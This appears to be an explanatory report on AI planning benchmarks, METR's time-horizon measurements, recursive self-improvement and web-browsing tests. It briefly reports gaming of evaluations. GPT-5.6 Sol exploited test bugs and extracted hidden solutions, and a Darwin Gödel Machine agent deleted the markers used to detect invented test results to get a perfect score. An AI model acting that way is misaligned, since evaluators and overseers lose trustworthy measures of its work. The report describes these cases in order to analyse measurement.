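A common example is Blocksworld, where a hand moves blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack a block on another, or unstack it. It holds one block at a time and can't move a block that has something on top. To stack block B on block C, the hand must be holding B, and C must have nothing on it. Afterwards, B is on C and the hand is empty.

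Suppose C is on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The order of moves matters, so a planner has to look beyond the move that seems to make the most progress. Someone who clears A and immediately stacks it on B has achieved half the goal, but can't put B on C without taking A off again. Putting B on C first, while C is still on A, leaves A under two blocks.

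Three blocks can be arranged in only 13 ways, so trial and error is enough. But five blocks have 501 arrangements, and ten have almost 59 million. Classical planners, the programs that solve such problems, typically estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the most promising ones first.

### Reasoning, recall and execution

Planning is one kind of reasoning. Predicting where a set of blocks will be after six given moves also takes reasoning, but the solver doesn't have to choose the moves. *PlanBench* tests planning and prediction separately. GPT-4 predicted the final state correctly in 31.8% of 600 problems and wrote a valid plan for 34.3%, so its poor planning may partly reflect trouble keeping track of the blocks.

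Recalling a familiar plan is also different from making a new one. A model that lists the steps for organising a wedding may have read hundreds of such lists. One *PlanBench* test gives the model a problem and its solution, then the same problem with the parts of the goal in a different order. An early instruction-following version of GPT-3 solved 77.8% of these, where it could copy the plan it had been shown, but only 6.8% of new problems.

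Carrying out a plan requires skills beyond planning, such as noticing that an action has failed, so a model can plan well and still fail at the task. Tests that check a written plan don't measure these skills, while tests of agents measure them together with planning.

### PlanBench and its disguised problems

To make recall less useful, *PlanBench* includes disguised problems. The rules stay the same, but misleading words or random strings replace the names of actions and objects. In the "Mystery" version of Blocksworld, the actions have names such as "attack" and "feast". The renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, which doesn't use the meanings of the names.

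Language models did badly at planning for several years. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found a large improvement, though o1 was still far from a perfect score. A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), noted that o1 was expensive to run and that its plans were not guaranteed to work. Adding a separate program to check the plans provided that guarantee and improved the results.

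### Language models against classical planners

The early failures are no longer typical of the best models. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems of eight types from an international planning competition. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in *PlanBench*. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. The table shows how many problems each system solved.

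| System | Standard names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems over Scorpion Maidu is small, and the two did well on different types of problem. Gemini solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. On problems about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The three planners together would have solved 253 problems if the best one had been used for each type.

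The result also depends on accepting any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the towers from scratch. This method always works and needs almost no search, so solving a problem with hundreds of blocks may depend more on keeping track of the blocks accurately than on planning. According to Corrêa and colleagues, classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

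Disguising the names doesn't rule out recall either, because a model can still recognise a problem from its structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it often did so for four of the eight types of problem, including Blocksworld. But recognition can't explain most of its success, because disguising the names reduced the number of problems it solved by the same amount on those four types (from 104 to 97) as on the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134).

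The planners ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and often finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A planner is probably the better choice for anyone who already has a formal description of a problem, but a language model can start from a request in ordinary English.

### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) reported a much bleaker result. The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, using four puzzles that they could make steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying people across a river.

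On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or outperformed the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, the accuracy of both fell to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues took as a sign of fundamental limitations.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, made three main objections:

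- Some answers were too long to write out. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At ten tokens per move, the answer would need about 330,000 tokens, five times the reasoning limit that Corrêa and colleagues report for Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the automatic scoring counted them as failures.
- The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi is long but follows a simple rule, while a river crossing can take few moves and a lot of search.

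The second objection invalidates the results for the impossible puzzles but doesn't affect the other three games. The first applies only when the answer is too long for the model to output. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens, which is short enough, so a model that fails there fails for some other reason.

A model that can plan could still fail long Tower of Hanoi puzzles because of occasional slips. Suppose a model knows the rule but gets each move right only 99.9% of the time. It would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model's understanding is the same throughout. The failure still matters to a user who needs every move to be right, but it isn't good evidence that the model can't plan.

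Later models can also write much longer plans. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator. However, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that a reasoning model still went abruptly from succeeding to failing, though it leaves open whether other models do the same.

Output limits remain a problem for testers. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) limits responses to 2,048 tokens. At ten tokens per action, a model would reach that limit after about 200 actions, even if it wrote nothing else.

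### METR's time horizon

Another approach is to measure the length of the tasks an agent can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon for this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

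Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. One asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the tasks several times and fits a curve:

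P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from educational testing that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for capabilities, but here the difficulty is the logarithm of human time. With a β of 0.6 and a horizon of two hours, a model succeeds at 80% of 24-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

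The first four rows below come from the table METR (2026) published in January with an enlarged set of tasks. The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
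| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the corrected figure for Opus 4.5 is about 4.9 hours. It is the most recent figure here with a reasonably narrow interval.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting about 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

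### Why the later estimates are unstable

In May 2026 METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails to locate the model's horizon, and it was running out of tasks that models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

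As a simplified example, suppose a model's horizon depended entirely on five 16-hour tasks, with a β of 0.6. The estimated horizon would be 26 hours if the model completed three of them and about 80 hours if it completed four.

Cheating makes a model's horizon even harder to estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden solutions. Its estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those attempts, and METR considered none of these figures reliable.

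METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a third-hand figure, citing The Information, of about a human working week for GPT-6 Astra's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that human time may not track difficulty in the same way for longer tasks. METR would have to check this before comparing the new horizons with the old ones.

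### Planning, reliability and recovery

Small error rates add up over the steps of a task, as they do over a long list of instructions. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from an error completes 100 steps with a probability of:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 69-step task about half the time. With 99.9% reliability, it would complete a 693-step task about half the time, a horizon ten times as long with no improvement in planning. Recovering from mistakes can have the same effect. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps, but notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes, also gets through about 700 steps half the time.

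*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether success declines with task length at a constant rate, like radioactive decay. If it did, an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured gaps are larger, so a single constant error rate doesn't fit them. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, on the older set of tasks, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, an elevenfold difference.

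METR normally runs each task six times. Of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded at about a third in every run and failed at another third in every run. If each run were a coin toss, all six would have the same result only about 3% of the time. GPT-5 must therefore have lacked something needed for the tasks it always failed, which could have been knowledge, a good plan or a tool it knew how to use.

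Kwa and colleagues looked at what went wrong in 63 failed runs by two older models.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Mistakes in mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Poor planning and poor choice of tools together caused fewer than a fifth of each model's failures. The biggest change was that o1 rarely repeated an action that had already failed. The sample is small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks, but the table supports Kwa and colleagues' view that greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes drove much of the increase in horizons. They also credit better logical reasoning and tool use.

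Models can also fail when they don't have to plan. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments that gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed. Models that answered without reasoning made more errors per step after they had made some, while Qwen3 with reasoning switched on was still fairly stable at the hundredth turn. Researchers could extend this to METR's tasks by giving an agent an expert's plan and measuring how much its horizon rises. A small rise would mean that planning wasn't what held the agent back.

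### Planning as an indicator

Planning scores have risen along with models' other scores. GPT-3.5 solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR measured, a doubling of the 80% horizon was associated with a rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of these studies tested for transfer from planning to other tasks, so these trends don't show it.

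A classical planner can plan well without having general ability. Scorpion Maidu, for example, solved more of the standard problems than all but one of the language models, yet it can't answer a question about history or even read a planning problem written in English. GPT-4.1, by contrast, could write programs and explain contracts, but it solved only 20 of the 360 problems, and none when the names were disguised.

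A planning score is probably more informative about a language model than about a planner, because the model needs skills that are useful elsewhere. It has to understand the description, keep track of hundreds of facts and write a long answer without a mistake. One score may still not be enough for a language model. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) presents evidence for two distinct planning abilities.

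The time horizon is a broader test, but most of its tasks have clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks only when those tasks take people up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, far below what benchmark trends suggest. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustments. Part of the gap may arise because METR's human times come mostly from people new to the task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems.

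Models also fall short on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations in its November tests, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation requires both planning and deciding what is worth measuring, whereas a classical planning problem specifies the goal.

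## Recursive self-improvement

A system improves itself recursively when it improves the process that produces better versions of itself or better successors. Suppose a language model finds a better way to choose training data, and its developers use that method to train the next model. The improvement is recursive if the next model is even better at choosing training data, but not if it is only better at writing poetry.

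People use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include machine tools, since factories use them to make better machine tools. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, it means an AI system that designs and develops its own successor entirely autonomously.

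### Four things that share the name

- A model corrects itself when it rereads an answer, notices a wrong sum and fixes it. Its weights and harness stay the same, so it may make the same mistake tomorrow.
- A program edits its own code when, for example, an agent adds a better search tool to its harness. This is recursive only if the new tool also helps the agent make later changes.
- AI speeds up human researchers when they use it to write code and run experiments. People still choose the goals and check the results, so the pace depends partly on them.
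- A closed loop has no people in it. AI systems decide what to try, run the experiments, train a successor and put it to work.

A company whose AI writes most of its code has sped up its human researchers. For recursive self-improvement, it would also need an AI that decides which code is worth writing.

### From Good's argument to automated research

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument about recursive self-improvement in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could continue without speeding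 up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" from 2001 and may have coined it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. He described a "seed AI" that would understand its own design and rewrite it.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized recursive self-improvement as the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites. It makes a change only after proving that the change will bring more expected reward than continuing to search for a better one. The proof protects it from harmful changes, provided its assumptions about its hardware and environment are correct. But such proofs are extremely hard to find for a useful program, and nobody knows how to find them for a neural network with billions of weights.

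Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that recursive improvement doesn't need an agent that rewrites itself. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires competence at everything. Developers can automate these tasks one at a time, and as they do, advances in AI increasingly speed up AI research. Drexler considers this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. Such research might produce a general-purpose agent, but he sees no natural role for one in doing it.

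Drexler seems to have been about half right. As he predicted, AI companies are automating research task by task, and their models don't rewrite their own weights. But the companies use the same general-purpose models for many of the tasks, whereas he expected a variety of specialised tools. He also reasons that if developers can automate any given set of human tasks, they can automate all of AI research. Even if that is true, the last few tasks could take much longer to automate than the others, and might hold up the rest of the research until then.

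### Programs that improve programs

In 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with trial and error. It starts with a coding agent that reads records of its own failures, proposes a change to its harness and writes the code for it. The researchers' software then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to an archive if it works. Later rounds can start from any version in the archive, so a change that lowers the score at first may still lead to a better agent.

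After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the test problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the original. Its improvements included better tools for editing files. But the underlying language model never changed, so changes to the harness could improve results only up to the model's limits. When the researchers set one version the goal of no longer inventing test results, it cheated by removing the markers they used to detect invented results, and got a perfect score.

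Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, usually works on programs other than itself. Gemini language models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs serve as examples for the next suggestions. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, credit it with faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and improvements to chip circuits. It also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut total training time by about 1%.

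Gemini therefore helped reduce the compute needed to train Gemini, but the effect was small. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, ordinary progress saves another 1% every three or four days. AlphaEvolve also needs an automatic test for whatever it improves, such as timing a matrix multiplication, and no program can score a new research direction in the same way.

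### When improvement accelerates

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on two numbers. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the level of the software, measured by how little training compute it needs to reach a given capability, and let L be the amount of research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

The return to effort is λ. If λ is 1, twice as much effort makes the software improve twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work, twice as much effort speeds up progress by only 41%. The other number, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays constant, the growth rate halves each time the software's quality doubles.

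Now suppose that AI supplies all the research effort, and that software twice as good supplies twice as much of it. L then rises in proportion to A, and with suitable units:

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 87%, as long as the last, and if it is −0.2, each takes about 115% as long. The table shows the effect when the first doubling takes a year.

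| λ − β | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 3.5 years | 20.2 years |

AI does all the research in every row, so full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion, contrary to Good's conclusion. In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to run into limits long before that point, bending the curve into an S shape, but they say nobody knows where those limits are for automated AI research.

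Computing power is one possible limit. Researchers need it to run experiments, and better software doesn't immediately supply more chips. Suppose that λ is 1 and β is 0.8, so the loop would accelerate if AI labour were all that mattered. Suppose also that research effort depends on both AI labour and the computing power for experiments, E:

L = A^0.6 × E^0.4

If E stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(0.6 − 0.8), or A^(−0.2), so the chip shortage has moved the loop from the top row of the table to the bottom row.

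The example assumes that more AI labour can partly make up for fewer experiments, for instance by choosing them more carefully. If it can't, extra AI researchers would have to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well labour can replace computing power was inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

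Some improvements also work well only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that estimated algorithmic progress at 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest ones. An AI lab could therefore discover excellent algorithms but have to wait for enough chips to benefit from them. Revenue from better models pays for more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this wider economic loop to be slower.

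### Measurements from inside the companies

Most of the data on automated AI research comes from the companies doing it. The table shows figures that Anthropic reported about its own work.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | More than 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
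| Average speed-up on a training-code task | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
| Next research step judged better than the human's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| AI research and development work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, so an eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Programmers can also fix a problem by deleting code, which this measure doesn't capture.

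In the training-code task, Claude has to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without changing what it computes. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude's 52-fold speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. However, the task didn't require Claude to decide what was worth optimising.

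Choosing the next step of an investigation requires more judgement. Anthropic selected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the models' suggestions 64% of the time, but only about 20% of the time on another 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice.

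Anthropic also had a group of agents investigate whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, but their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents designed all the experiments, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. This fits Anthropic's overall assessment that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals.

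The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its research using Slack messages and other internal records, and placed no part of it at AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

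OpenAI had aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It published an update on automating research that month, as Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company said in July that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is hard to interpret without the starting share, because a rise from 0.01% to 1% would also be a hundredfold increase.

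### From faster tasks to faster progress

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites research showing that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

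Even a correct answer would not give the speed-up of the whole company, because part of the work takes as long as before. Suppose AI makes 60% of the work of developing a model four times as fast and leaves the other 40% unchanged. The project then takes:

0.4 + 0.6 / 4 = 0.55 of the original time

If AI does 60% of a project's work four times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the project finishes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI did that 60% instantly, the project would still finish only 2.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has seen this effect because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it. An Anthropic study described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* found that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

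METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October 2026, published an estimate of the overall effect on 5 November. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR based this estimate on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results. Allowing for other uncertainties, it estimated a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. In informal Slack polls, some employees had said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

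METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considers this figure highly uncertain. It concluded that growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase, and without AI, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found that Claude mostly helped researchers rather than replacing them.

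This is better evidence than a staff survey, but outsiders can't fully check it. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said the details could help others go faster. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate how much the models improved. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster.

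The interval includes 2, so METR's result doesn't establish whether the pace has doubled. It does show that AI research can accelerate considerably while people remain in charge of it. METR had criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report for overlooking this possibility.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when growth keeps speeding up with no increase in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. A doubling in the speed of progress doesn't necessarily meet this definition, because an AI lab could get a single boost from coding agents and then continue at a steady, faster pace.

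To estimate whether this is happening, they first compare research results with research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year, so keeping progress at a constant rate required about twice the effort for every doubling of efficiency. The loop is therefore self-sustaining if a doubling of efficiency produces models that more than double the research effort.

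Their other estimates imply that a doubling of efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. Each point would therefore have to increase research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as the staff survey suggests, the increase per point was:

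4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

At 9% per point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by a little under 50%, but research effort would have to double for the feedback to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback probably wasn't strong enough to do so over this period, especially since the fourfold figure is likely too high.

The effect per point may have recently risen above the average. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the increase was about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect per point has been growing. Their calculation helps organise the evidence, but the data are too poor to rule out that the loop is already self-sustaining.

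*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same idea as a reproduction number, like those used for diseases. If every improvement leads to another half its size in the next development cycle, a 10-point gain is followed by gains of 5, 2.5 and so on, bringing the total to 20 points. If each improvement led to a larger one, the total would have no such limit. The model implies that a lab could cross the threshold between these two cases before anyone noticed an acceleration, and that progress could also be rapid without crossing it. The speed of progress alone, such as METR's 1.9, therefore can't show which side of the threshold a lab is on.

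### A process on a list of capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika list recursive self-improvement as a general capability, although it is a process. One justification is that AI research draws on many abilities. For example, a researcher who wants to know why a new model is worse at arithmetic has to read earlier papers, think of possible causes, write training code, plan experiments within a budget, and notice when a surprising result is only a bug. A model that could do all this unaided would almost certainly be good at many other tasks, at least among those that people do on a computer.

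A program can also improve itself without having any of these abilities. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a machine, and some compilers also make programs run faster. Such a compiler can process its own code and produce a faster version of itself. The faster version follows the same rules, so it can't do anything new, and running it on its own code again produces no further gain.

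Claude's training-code task falls between these cases. It requires programming skill, but the goal is fixed and success is measured by time. Models could become very good at such tasks while making little progress on work that is harder to score. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. In their model, software efficiency could therefore accelerate while AI's usefulness to lawyers or nurses does not.

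Narrow improvement can also reach a limit. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, reducing one's use to zero only doubles the efficiency of the whole. For further gains, AI has to improve the other process too, which may require abilities it lacks.

Anthropic expects the skills needed for automated AI research to transfer to other sciences, but none of its measurements tests this. An ordinary transfer test would show whether research skills are useful in other fields, but it would miss the main reason self-improvement matters, which is that a model can help build a more capable successor. A model that gets better at AI research may answer legal questions just as it did before, while the successor it helps build answers them much better.

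To detect that effect, a company could give two teams the same computing power but different AI assistants, then compare how well the resulting models perform on a wide range of tasks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest similar experiments, in which companies would randomly vary each team's labour and computing power, but warn that these would be expensive.

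## Internet use

A model's score on a test it takes online depends on both its internet access and its skill in using the internet. That skill includes searching, judging pages, operating websites, and combining what the model finds.

### One question, step by step

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) describes an early language model that could browse the web. Researchers at OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands for searching Bing, following a link, finding a phrase on the page, scrolling, going back, quoting a passage and finishing. At each step, the model received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its progress, and replied with one command.

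Suppose an agent with these commands gets a question from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, that *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reprints. It asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record pace, using the smallest distance on Wikipedia's page about the Moon. The agent could proceed like this:

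1. It works out that it needs Kipchoge's record time, the length of a marathon and the distance to the Moon.
2. It searches for the record and finds two candidates, his official best of 2:01:09 and a faster run in 2019 that didn't count as a record. It has to decide which one the question means, although here both lead to the same rounded answer.
3. It opens the page about the Moon and looks for "perigee", the point in the orbit closest to the Earth. If it uses the Moon's average distance instead, its answer will be a thousand hours too high.
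4. It quotes both passages, because it will no longer see the pages when it writes its answer.
5. It finishes browsing, divides the distance by the speed and rounds the result.

The first and last steps need no internet access. A model that can't break the question into parts or can't divide will fail, however good its search engine is.

GPT-3 couldn't use the browser at first because it didn't know the commands, so access alone would not have helped. Nakano and colleagues trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser to answer questions. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and used most of them to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model ranked highest. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time,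 and to the most popular answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

### What the tests measure

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts, using 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check. One asks for the name of a learning institution, given clues such as a three-day event it held in 2002. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the benchmark's creators confirmed that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could solve the questions. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting scores of about 84% for a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent and 87% for several working together.

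The GAIA benchmark mixes web searches with other everyday work, such as reading spreadsheets and interpreting images. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) reported that people answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. The best result in an excerpt from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) is 64.8%, for Claude Opus 4 on the 165 public questions. GAIA barely tests the ability to operate websites, since it leaves out actions such as uploading files and posting comments, as *AIOS* (2024) notes.

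WebArena tests agents on working copies of websites, such as an online shop and a forum, where they have to click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic added a section on WebArena to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5.

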